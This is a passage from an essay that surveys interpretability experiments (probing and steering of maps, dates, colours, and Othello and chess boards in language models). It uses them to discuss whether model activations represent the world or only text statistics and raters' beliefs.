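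In a second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles. They listed the ten passages in which each change hurt prediction most. For one space neuron, all ten passages were about climate. In the worst case, the probability of the correct Köppen climate code fell to about an eighth of its original value. For the other space neuron, the model had to predict "Europe" or a part of it in seven of the ten passages. Zeroing the time neurons mostly made the model worse at predicting titles, such as the name of the album that a single released in 1993 came from.

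These passages suggest that the model uses location and date to predict other things that depend on them. However, almost any neuron will have ten passages that its removal affects most, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average effect of removing a neuron or the effect of removing neurons unrelated to space and time.

### Pushing cities across the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, moved the activations for whole city names. They used two text-trained models that are small by current standards, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. First they trained probes to predict each city's latitude and longitude. They then changed a city's activation h in small steps,

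h ← h − ∂L/∂h

where L is the distance between the probe's prediction and the city's true location. Each step brings the decoded location closer to the true one. Reversing the sign pushes it away.

In the first test, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The classifier's accuracy rose as they moved activations in an earlier layer toward the true locations, and fell as they moved them away. Random changes made no difference. When they moved Tokyo's activations toward Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country. Because the classifier is not part of GPT-Neo, the test shows that the change reaches the last layer but doesn't show that GPT-Neo uses it.

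The second test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt was a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", and the researchers changed the city's activation at layer 12. Moving the activation 80 steps toward the city's true location raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving it 80 steps away lowered accuracy by about 0.5, to nearly zero.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best possible performance. But if accuracy fell by about 0.5 to nearly zero, the model originally got only about half the countries right. If errors in the map had caused many of its wrong answers, correcting the map should have fixed more of them. Perhaps the model mostly finds a city's country some other way.

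The large drop is also weaker evidence than it seems, because steps away from the truth can go much farther than steps toward it. Suppose each step toward the true location removes 5% of the remaining error, and each step away adds 5%. After 80 steps, an error of 1,000 km either shrinks to about 17 km or grows to about 50,000 km, more than the Earth's circumference. An activation that far from its usual range could disrupt the model whether or not the model uses latitude and longitude. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help rule this out, but Chen and colleagues report none for this test.

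Chen and colleagues also trained some probes to minimize distance on a sphere instead of errors in latitude and longitude. Pushing activations with these probes improved the classifier more than pushing with the latitude and longitude probes, by an extra 0.025 in accuracy for DeBERTa-v2. They conclude that the models have learned something about the geometry of the Earth. But they built the sphere into the probes, so these probes may have done better only because they found a better direction to push in.

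### From countries to capitals

A vector offset is the difference between two activations. If the offset from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is about the same as the offset from "China" to "Beijing", a model can find any country's capital by adding that one vector to the country's activation. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives evidence that GPT-2 Medium does something like this.

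Researchers asked a language model for the capital of Poland and checked, after each layer, which word it would output if processing stopped there. The word changed from "Poland" at layer 18 to "Warsaw" at layer 19 because part of layer 19 added a single vector to the running activation. To test whether the vector would work in other contexts, they inserted it into layers 18 to 23 while the model read meaningless strings such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". These strings contain no request for a capital, and without the intervention the model would continue with "China".

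With the vector added, the correct capital typically rose from about tenth to about third among the model's predictions. It came first for 21.3% of countries. For about 37%, the intervention had no real effect, perhaps because the model only weakly associated the country with its capital. The intervention sometimes produced a different city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was smaller in GPT-J, a larger model. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of a country-to-capital vector also working in GPT-J on ordinary sentences. With the vector added, GPT-J continues a sentence about visiting Mongolia with Ulaanbaatar.

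A vector from a question about Poland can turn "China" into "Beijing" only if the activations for the two countries have roughly the same relation to the activations for their capitals. Williams takes this as a hint that some models meet the condition of causal sensitivity, although Merullo and colleagues didn't change any of the offsets to see whether the answers changed accordingly. The shared vector also can't encode where a capital lies within its country, since Warsaw is in central Poland and Beijing is in northeastern China.

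### Left, right, above and below

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied spatial relations in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Their prompts described simple arrangements of objects, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. They found a direction in activation space for each of six relations, then kept only the three dimensions in which these directions varied most.

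In this reduced three-dimensional space, opposite relations such as left and right pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the average activations for "above" and "right" gave a vector within about 7 degrees of the average for "diagonally above and right". In the full activation space the angle was 67 degrees, so most of what distinguishes these phrases lies outside the three dimensions.

Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the model uses the directions by adding one of them to the activation at the last token of a prompt and asking where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 trials. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain why the rate for "behind" was so much lower.

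Steering just before the answer may make the word "left" more likely without changing the position the model represents for the book. Asking where the cup is relative to the book could distinguish these possibilities. If steering changes the book's represented position to the left of the cup, the model should also answer that the cup is to the right of the book.

### Steering along a curve

Most steering moves activations in a straight line. But if the activations for the days of the week form a loop, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where activations rarely lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight lines with paths that follow the loop, which is an example of a manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface).

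Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28, near the end of the network. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer, which gave one point per weekday, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven points. They also fitted a closed curve for months, and open curves for letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

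They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each question, an output is a list of probabilities, one for each weekday and one for everything else. When the answer is Wednesday, most of the remaining probability goes to nearby days such as Tuesday and Thursday, so the outputs also form a loop. To measure the distance between two lists p and q, the researchers took the square root of each probability:

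d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

This distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that share no possible answer. The table gives the correlations between distances on the output curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

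These correlations compare the model's activations with its own outputs, not with the calendar or the alphabet. The figures for the curves are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers used the known order of the items to fit both curves. Suppose the letters had arbitrary codes that were all equally far apart. If we joined the codes in alphabetical order, letters far apart in the alphabet would still be far apart along the curve because more steps separate them, and the correlation would again be close to 1.

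The straight-line distances between activations don't depend on how the points are joined. If the codes were arbitrary, these distances would all be equal and couldn't correlate with distances between outputs. The correlation of 0.89 for weekdays is therefore better evidence of a real arrangement than the 0.999 for ages.

For the steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues took every pair of items and replaced the activation at layer 28 with each of 50 points on the way from one to the other. In one condition the points lay on a straight line between the activations h₀ and h₁:

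h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

The interventions followed either a straight line or a fitted curve. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and in some cases, near the middle of the line, unrelated words became more likely than any single item. On average, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than outputs along the line.

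Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations shapes what the model does. The activations clearly control the answer, but arbitrary codes for the days would produce much the same contrast between the curved and straight paths. A curve that visits the codes in calendar order from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday's and Wednesday's, so the answers come out in order, while a straight line skips them. Showing that the arrangement matters would require changing it, for example by moving Tuesday's activation to the far side of the loop and checking whether the model makes different mistakes.

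Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backward from outputs, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This confirms that the fitted curve describes the activations behind normal answers. But any path that makes the model answer Tuesday and then Wednesday has to pass near activations that produce those answers, however those activations are arranged.

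Another experiment used a layout that the model couldn't have learned in training. The researchers assigned 25 words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by wandering between neighboring squares. The model's activations formed a curved sheet with the grid's layout. Steering along one dimension of the sheet changed the predicted word's horizontal position but barely affected its vertical position. The grid exists only in the program that produced the list and in the order of the words, so a model can build a usable layout from patterns in text that doesn't describe a place.

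### Does Llama use the circle of months?

By layer 28, a late layer, the model has already computed the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model computes it. They found that, to get the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than starting at August on the circle and moving halfway around.

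Their method swaps part of an activation between two prompts. They searched for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then replaced only that part of the activation:

h_new = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

h comes from the original prompt and h′ from the other one. If R carries the starting month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October.

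Just before the second half of layer 18, swapping the starting month worked almost every time with only eight directions. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked far less often, and swapping the answer began to work. The model therefore combines the starting month and the number of months in the second half of layer 18. Questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary addition, showed the same pattern.

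Feucht and colleagues found that the activation for the word "August" lies on a circle of months in many layers. But at the last token of the question, where the model computes the answer, they couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a less prominent circle.

Swaps between different kinds of question give stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the result of "6+8=" into any question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. A position on a circle of months would be the same for 2 and 14, so it couldn't determine which number the model gave. Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the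 swap produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The addition itself uses other circles. A circle with period T places a number n at an angle of 360° × n/T. On the circle with period 10, 14 lies at the same point as 4, so its position gives its last digit. The circle with period 2 places 14 with the even numbers, and the circle with period 20 separates it from 4. The model combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary addition and could also use them to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the changes had to be large.

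Most of this work depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18. Turning them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. With only these neurons left on in that part of the layer, accuracy was still 86%.

Llama therefore doesn't seem to use the circle of months to add months, even though the circle matches the world and would suit the task. The circle could still have other uses. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and didn't study how it gets 8 from "August" or February from 14. They also didn't ask it about earlier months or the time between two months, which might rely more on the circle.

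The model may still use a different structural correspondence, between the order of the numbers and the order of the months. Adding 6 to 8 corresponds to moving forward six months from August, and the model gets the right month partly because the two orders match. The addition also combines two quantities rather than looking up a stored answer, so it comes closer than steering along a curve to what theories of structural representation require.

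### Steering color

For color, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, steered PaliGemma 2, a model that takes both images and text. Google built it by adding an image processor to the text model Gemma 2 and training the combination on images with text. Gan and colleagues took a direction for "red" from Gemma 2 and added it to PaliGemma 2's activations for a yellow-orange picture.

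As the intervention grew stronger, the model's most likely name for the color changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. In four other examples, green became teal and then blue, purple became pink and then red, red became purple and then blue, and yellow became orange and then red. We would expect these intermediate names if directions for similar colors lie close together. If the codes were arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect a mixture of yellow and red to produce "orange".

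This is limited evidence about models trained only on text. The direction came from text, but the layers that responded to it had also been trained on images, which could have taught them how colors blend. Gan and colleagues also present only five examples. A similar experiment on a text-only model could shift the activation for "yellow" toward "red" in a sentence about a shirt and check whether the model describes the shirt as orange.

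### Separating the world from the text

A model's map of places matches both the places and the statistics of their names, so evidence that the model uses the map doesn't establish which match explains its success. Williams proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would adjust the activations in one layer to match the real structure more closely, and separately adjust them to match the word statistics more closely. If the model relies on the match with the world, the first change should improve its performance more, and loosening that match should hurt performance more than loosening the match with the word statistics.

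The experiment needs cases where the two structures differ, such as countries whose best-known city isn't the capital. For a map, we could choose cities that appear together in text much more or less often than their distance would suggest. We would compute one set of target distances from a real map and another from co-occurrence counts, then move the activations equally far toward each, because a larger change might have more effect simply by disturbing the model more.

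Williams sees the experiment by Chen and colleagues as a step in this direction, but it lacks the comparison. They moved the models' representations of cities toward and away from the true locations, but never toward the positions that word statistics would give. They also scored the models by whether the answers were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. Williams argues that such a model succeeds when it gives a high probability to whatever the text says next, even if that is false. The other experiments on place, time and color don't make the comparison either. For instance, Wurgaft and colleagues steered along only one curve, and Feucht and colleagues compared two ways of computing an answer rather than two things that the activations could match.

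The test would also depend on which statistics we chose. If a better match with real distances helped more than a better match with co-occurrence counts, the model would be relying on more than those counts. But a model could have learned its map from statements in the training text about where places are. A measure of the text that included those statements would be much closer to the real map, so there would be fewer cases where the two differ enough to test.

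## What counts as success for a system that predicts text

Williams's experiment needs two structures to compare and a way to score the model. Moving a model's activations closer to the real map might make its answers about places more accurate but its predictions of ordinary text worse. Whether that change helped depends on what the model is supposed to do. We therefore have to specify the task before we can test success relevance, the condition that performance depends on how well the internal relations match the external ones.

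### Two descriptions of one answer

When a model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, its answer is both true and a likely next token. Checking whether it is true means treating the text as meaningful and comparing it with the facts, while checking whether it is likely means treating the text as a string of tokens and comparing it with what people tend to write.

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model, which still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but if its task is to predict what people write, it has succeeded, because almost everyone still writes "Warsaw".

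The two descriptions would also give the model's activations different contents. Suppose the model uses a relation between its activations for "Poland" and "Warsaw". The model now misrepresents Poland if that relation has to match the one between a country and its capital, but it is as accurate as before if the relation has to match a pattern in how people use the two names.

If we stipulate the task, as Harding does for language models, then what a model represents depends on who is studying it. A geographer and a linguist could assign different contents to the same activation without either being wrong. Søgaard reports a related complaint by Frances Egan about Shea's theory. Shea requires that a structural match directly explain success, and Egan thinks we judge directness partly by which explanation is simpler. It is hard to see how our preference for simple explanations could determine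 what a state represents.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, appeals instead to norms for using a model. Ruyant asks what a language model represents for its users, in the way a street map represents a city, rather than what its activations represent. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone tries to navigate Brussels with it, so using a model differently doesn't change what it represents. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by filtering the training data and tuning the model to act as an assistant.

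One of Ruyant's arguments is that some models split "undesired" into the tokens "und", "es" and "ired", which can stand for parts of the word but not for parts of whatever the word is about. The argument is weaker for activations, because attention combines information from several tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark, for instance, read a place's location from the activation at the last token of its name, which can reflect the whole name.

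### Taking the task from training

Williams uses the model's history to identify its task. For living things, Shea counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or maintain the behavior that produces them. This can happen through natural selection, an organism's own survival or learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at small black things that fly past. They kept this habit because most of those things were flies, which are food, so a frog that catches a flying pellet has failed.

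Training shapes a language model's behavior in a similar way. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is

−log P(actual next token)

If the next word is "Warsaw", training makes "Warsaw" more probable in that context, whether or not the sentence is true. Suppose pretraining resumes after Poland's capital has moved to Kraków, on text in which 95% of sentences about the capital say "Warsaw" and 5% say "Kraków". A model that gives the two names those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.20, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "Kraków", the true answer, a probability of 95% and "Warsaw" 5% has an average penalty of 2.85. Pretraining favors the first model. It often rewards true sentences too, but it does so because they are common.

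In feedback training, people may rate answers for honesty as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. If raters reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood helps explain why the model stops giving such answers. Williams concludes that a base model's task is to predict likely tokens, and that feedback training can also give a model the task of producing true or appropriate answers. The steering experiment should therefore score a base model by how well it predicts text and a chatbot by whether its answers are true.

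The difference between the two kinds of model may not be so sharp. Søgaard notes that the function of a language model is ambiguous, because its designers train it to predict tokens but also select models for their abilities. If a company trains several base models and keeps the one that answers factual questions best, the truth of its answers helps explain why the company kept it. But this selection is between whole models, so it tells us little about the function of any one feature.

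### Truth as a means to prediction

A system can represent things that aren't part of its task. A rat trying to reach food, for example, can benefit from a map of the maze. In the same way, a match between a base model's feature geometry and the world could help the model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, grant that training doesn't directly pressure a model to represent the truth, but argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation, including a suitable history of selection.

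Williams describes how truth could help a model predict text even when the likely text is false. Suppose a story has a character who is bad at geography. A model could start from the real pairs of countries and capitals and then shift its answer away from the truth. Or it could rely directly on statistical links between the names, with no step whose function is to match the real pairs. We can't tell from the task alone which of these a model does.

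Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect training to favor a match with the world. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens. These could include describing the world accurately. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model saves capacity by learning the variables behind the descriptions instead of memorizing each description. Reducing the prediction penalty is also mathematically equivalent to compressing text more efficiently.

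A model that needs the distances between a thousand cities could store one number for each of the 499,500 pairs. It could instead store a map, with two coordinates for each city and 2,000 numbers in all, and calculate any distance from those.

This argument explains why a model would have something like a map, but the map could still be a summary of word statistics. Co-occurrence counts can also have a compact structure, which is why a few waves can summarize how month names appear together. The hidden variable that best predicts what people write is also sometimes what they believe. Pretraining favors truth only where it helps predict the text, so it favors a mistake that most writers share. In the Polish example, a model that tracked the real capital would predict most sentences worse than one that tracked popular opinion.

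Coelho Mollo and Millière make only a tentative claim about pretraining, and mainly for narrow domains such as board games, where fixed rules determine which moves can come next. They add that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary task. After seeing several color names paired with amounts of red, green and blue, a model can supply the amounts for "cyan". They think success then depends on the color itself. But nothing checks the answer during the run. If the examples paired colors with the wrong amounts, a model could continue the pattern successfully by giving wrong amounts for cyan too.

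### When people give the rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on feedback training. They hold that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of doing so. They imagine judges who rank a model's answers only by factual accuracy. Training then preserves activations that carry information about the world because they help the model give accurate answers.

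A model can meet these conditions and still make mistakes. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than missing a real predator. Their alarm states still have the function of tracking predators, so an alarm is an error when no predator is there.

On this account, images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to represent the world. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned which captions go with which images, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gave its states the function of representing anything beyond the images and captions. SayCan used a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so in their view the robot added nothing to what the model's states represent. They think RT-2 is different because it learned to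 turn images and instructions into robot actions, and this training favored states that helped it succeed at physical tasks.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the same general theory of representation to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. If Poland's capital moved, a model that represents the capital itself would become wrong, but one that represents what people believe about the capital would still be right.

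In the Polish example, raters who haven't heard about the move will prefer "Warsaw", and training will reinforce that answer as strongly as if it were true. A pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed a frog, so looking like a fly isn't what kept the frog's habit going. But an answer that only looks true to a rater earns the full reward. Whether raters believe an answer therefore seems to explain the training better than whether it is true.

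A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can ask why the raters reward the answers they do. An artificial sweetener tastes as good to a child as sugar and can reinforce a habit just as well. But people probably enjoy sweetness because sweet foods gave their ancestors energy, so in a sense the sweetener fools the child. Similarly, if developers tell raters to reward true answers, check their work and dismiss careless raters, then truth helps explain the ratings. This reply is stronger for companies whose raters look up every answer than for those whose raters go by first impressions, because looking answers up ties the reward more closely to the facts. It is weakest for mistakes that the raters, the developers and their reference books all share.

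Other critics object that a model's connection to the world is secondhand. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that theories based on selection gained credibility from cases of animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training instead selects language models for producing adequate language, and it is the human raters who are connected to the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that training could give a model functions directed at particular things in the world.

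Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about things like quarks through long indirect chains. This is a good answer to the complaint that a model's link to the world is secondhand, but it doesn't show whether the model is connected to the facts or only to the raters' beliefs.

Søgaard objects to giving feedback training such a special role. If a base model already did so well that feedback training changed none of its weights, the chatbot and the base model would be identical, yet only the chatbot would have states that refer to the world. If people then shared and copied both models online, many identical files would differ in meaning because of their ancestry, which Søgaard finds absurd.

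Defenders of the historical view can accept this result, because a strip of metal in a thermostat has the function of responding to temperature, while an identical strip in a scrap heap doesn't. But they have to explain how training that leaves the weights unchanged can select anything. They could say that the training would have changed the weights if the answers had been worse, just as natural selection can preserve a trait by eliminating alternatives.

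### Meaning without reference

Some theorists think that a language model's states have meaning without referring to anything. On conceptual-role views, a term's meaning is its place in a network of inferences. Part of knowing what "car" means is knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Søgaard attributes this view of language models to Piantadosi and Hill and to Rapaport. Language models make many such inferences correctly, even in sentences they have never seen, so Søgaard suspects that even people who say models have no semantics would accept this much. Piantadosi and Hill also point out that many meaningful words have no obvious referent.

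A model's geometry could help determine these roles. If the model uses its map to infer that Marseille is south of Lyon from the fact that Lyon is north of Marseille, the map contributes to the meaning of both names. But the map would support the same kind of inference about two cities in Middle-earth, so the role by itself doesn't connect the names to France.

The Polish example is also difficult for the view that meaning is only a matter of the inferences inside the model. When the capital moves, those inferences stay the same and fit together as well as before, so it is hard to say what has become wrong with "Warsaw".

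*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) offers a more social version, which treats truth and reference as parts of linguistic practice rather than relations between language and something outside it. A proponent could say that the model's answer is wrong because well-informed speakers would have good reason to reject it. But the speakers' reason would be that the Polish government has moved, so the explanation still seems to depend on something outside language.

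The same work argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback. Since those people can distort the truth, nothing guarantees that a model represents the world. The work adds that models' tendency to invent facts is consistent with their not representing the world at all. However, we don't require such a guarantee of other representations. Early sea charts represented the sea even though they included islands that didn't exist. We would also expect a system that represents the world badly to invent facts.

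*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* distinguishes competence from content, arguing that a system can understand things relevant to the world without having states directed at the world. If that is right, even very good answers about Poland wouldn't show that any of a model's activations represent Poland.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that a model's words mean anything. The same expression can have several meanings, so something has to determine which one applies. When a person says "I'll meet you at the bank", the speaker's intention determines whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution. The paper argues that speakers' intentions and other attitudes determine the meaning of every expression, and that language models lack the required attitudes.

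This argument concerns the text models produce and would need a further step to apply to their activations. Cells in the visual cortex can represent the edges of objects, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, although the cells don't understand edges and presumably have no intentions. If activations can have content in the same way, a model's internal map could represent places even if its sentences meant nothing until somebody read them.

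### Rewards from automatic checks

Companies also train models on tasks that a program can check. For example, the model writes code, a computer runs it on test cases, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. No one has to judge each attempt. A program that crashes earns no reward even if it looks right to every expert, just as a pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed a frog. The human-beliefs view is therefore much less plausible for this kind of training. Running the code also connects programs to their output, a connection that Bender and Koller thought a model trained only on Java code would lack.

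Coelho Mollo and Millière's account seems to apply here, because training can favor activations that carry information about what a program will do. In a later post, they argue similarly that when a robot's training links perception with action, at least some of its internal states persist because they help it choose actions that have the right effects in the world.

They also ask what has the content when a language model is part of a larger system that runs code and uses tools. It might be the model, the whole system, or a process over many steps. Suppose a model runs its program, reads an error message and corrects the mistake. The message records what went wrong, so the model's activations may not need to represent it.

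Automatic checks don't remove human beliefs completely. Running a program determines whether it passes the tests, but people write the tests, and the quality of the tests depends on what those people know. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists (3, 1, 2), (5) and (2, 9). A program that starts with 0 and switches to each larger number it finds will pass all three. But given the list (−4, −2), it will answer 0 instead of −2. Training would reinforce this program because whoever wrote the tests didn't think of negative numbers.

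The content that a model could gain from such training is also mostly about programs and numbers. For geography, an automatic check might compare the model's answer with a stored list of capitals. If Poland moved its capital and nobody updated the list, the check would still reward "Warsaw", even after most human raters had heard the news. The check has to respond to the thing in question, and making it automatic doesn't ensure that it does.

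A thermometer provides a check that depends on conditions in the place itself. Suppose a model is trained to predict tomorrow's temperature in Oslo, and each prediction is compared with the next day's reading. No text contains the result when the model answers. A mistaken forecast earns no extra reward for being widely believed, so popular belief can't be the standard. We can still ask whether the model represents the temperature or only the thermometer's reading, since training against a broken thermometer would reward wrong predictions. The fuel gauge raised the same difficulty, which applies to animals as much as to language models.

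Even a good check gives a function only to the features that help the model pass it. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly limit their claim about feedback training to subjects on which the training emphasized accuracy. A model that learned to write working programs might come to represent the values of their variables. If none of those programs involved Poland, the training would give no new function to the model's map of Polish cities.

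## Board positions in models trained on game moves

In records of board games, the rules determine which moves can come next, so a common mistake about the board can't make an illegal move likely. Researchers can also compute the true board after every move and compare it with a model's activations. Most have used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess.

### What follows from the move d3

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

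In standard notation, letters name the columns and numbers name the rows. White starts with discs on d4 and e5, and Black with discs on d5 and e4. Suppose Black, who moves first, plays d3. The white disc on d4 now lies between black discs on d3 and d5, so it turns black. White can reply with c3, c5 or e3. If d4 had stayed white, White's legal moves would have been c5, d2, d6, e3 and f4.

The transcript so far contains only the token "d3", but anyone who knows the rules and the starting position can work out what is on every square, including that the disc on d4 has flipped. A model that didn't account for the flip would give no probability to c3, which White plays a third of the time when choosing at random, and would give some to three illegal moves.

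Different transcripts can also produce the same board. The sequence d3, c3, c4 and the sequence c4, c3, d3 both leave Black on c4, d3, d4, d5 and e4, and White on c3 and e5.

### Reading and editing the board

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used prompts to test whether models keep track of a chess board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside a model. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network with 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. It began with random weights and no information about which squares are neighbors. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

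The top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, had an error of 1.7% in the seventh layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe had an error of 26.2% on an untrained network, which suggests that the probes were not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. In the championship version, the nonlinear probes' error never fell below 9.4%.

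To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. They repeated the change in each later layer, because otherwise the next layer partly restored the original color. For example, the opening move d3 turns the disc on d4 from white to black. If we change the activations to make d4 white again, a model that relies on its internal board should stop predicting c3 and start predicting d2, d6 and f4.

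They took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The d4 example is one of these impossible boards, since Black always has four discs and White one after the first move. The training games contained no such boards, so the model couldn't have memorized their legal moves.

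### Mine, yours and empty

Linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

Let x be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when

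x · t = 1

In Othello, a disc's color can be written as the product of two values, each +1 or −1: one for whether the disc belongs to the player to move, and one for whose turn it is. A linear probe can add these values in any proportions but can't multiply them, so it can easily read whether the disc belongs to the player to move but can't recover its color. When Nanda and colleagues relabeled the squares as mine, yours or empty, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

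The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding one vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A similar vector erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The model also had a feature for discs that the latest move had flipped. Removing this feature for one disc made the model predict moves much as if that disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

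The model's internal board doesn't explain all of its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may use shortcuts late in the game, when any given empty square is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the board after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to combine shortcuts with the board.

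### Chess and larger models

Linear probes had worked poorly on a model trained on human Othello games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the model had been trained on too few games, and trained new models on 16 million human chess games played online. These models read the moves one character at a time. A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either color, which makes 13 possible states. Linear probes identified the right state 99.6% of the time in the larger of two trained models, compared with 74.7% in an untrained one.

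Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. The share was low without the edit mostly because the model moved the missing piece. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

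The chess models also encoded how good the players were. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a skill vector to the larger model raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of model, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers also aligned the activations of different models without labeled pairs, and found cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.97. They take this as strong evidence that the models learned the layout of the board, and as a counterexample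 to Bender and Koller's claims about what a system can learn from text alone.

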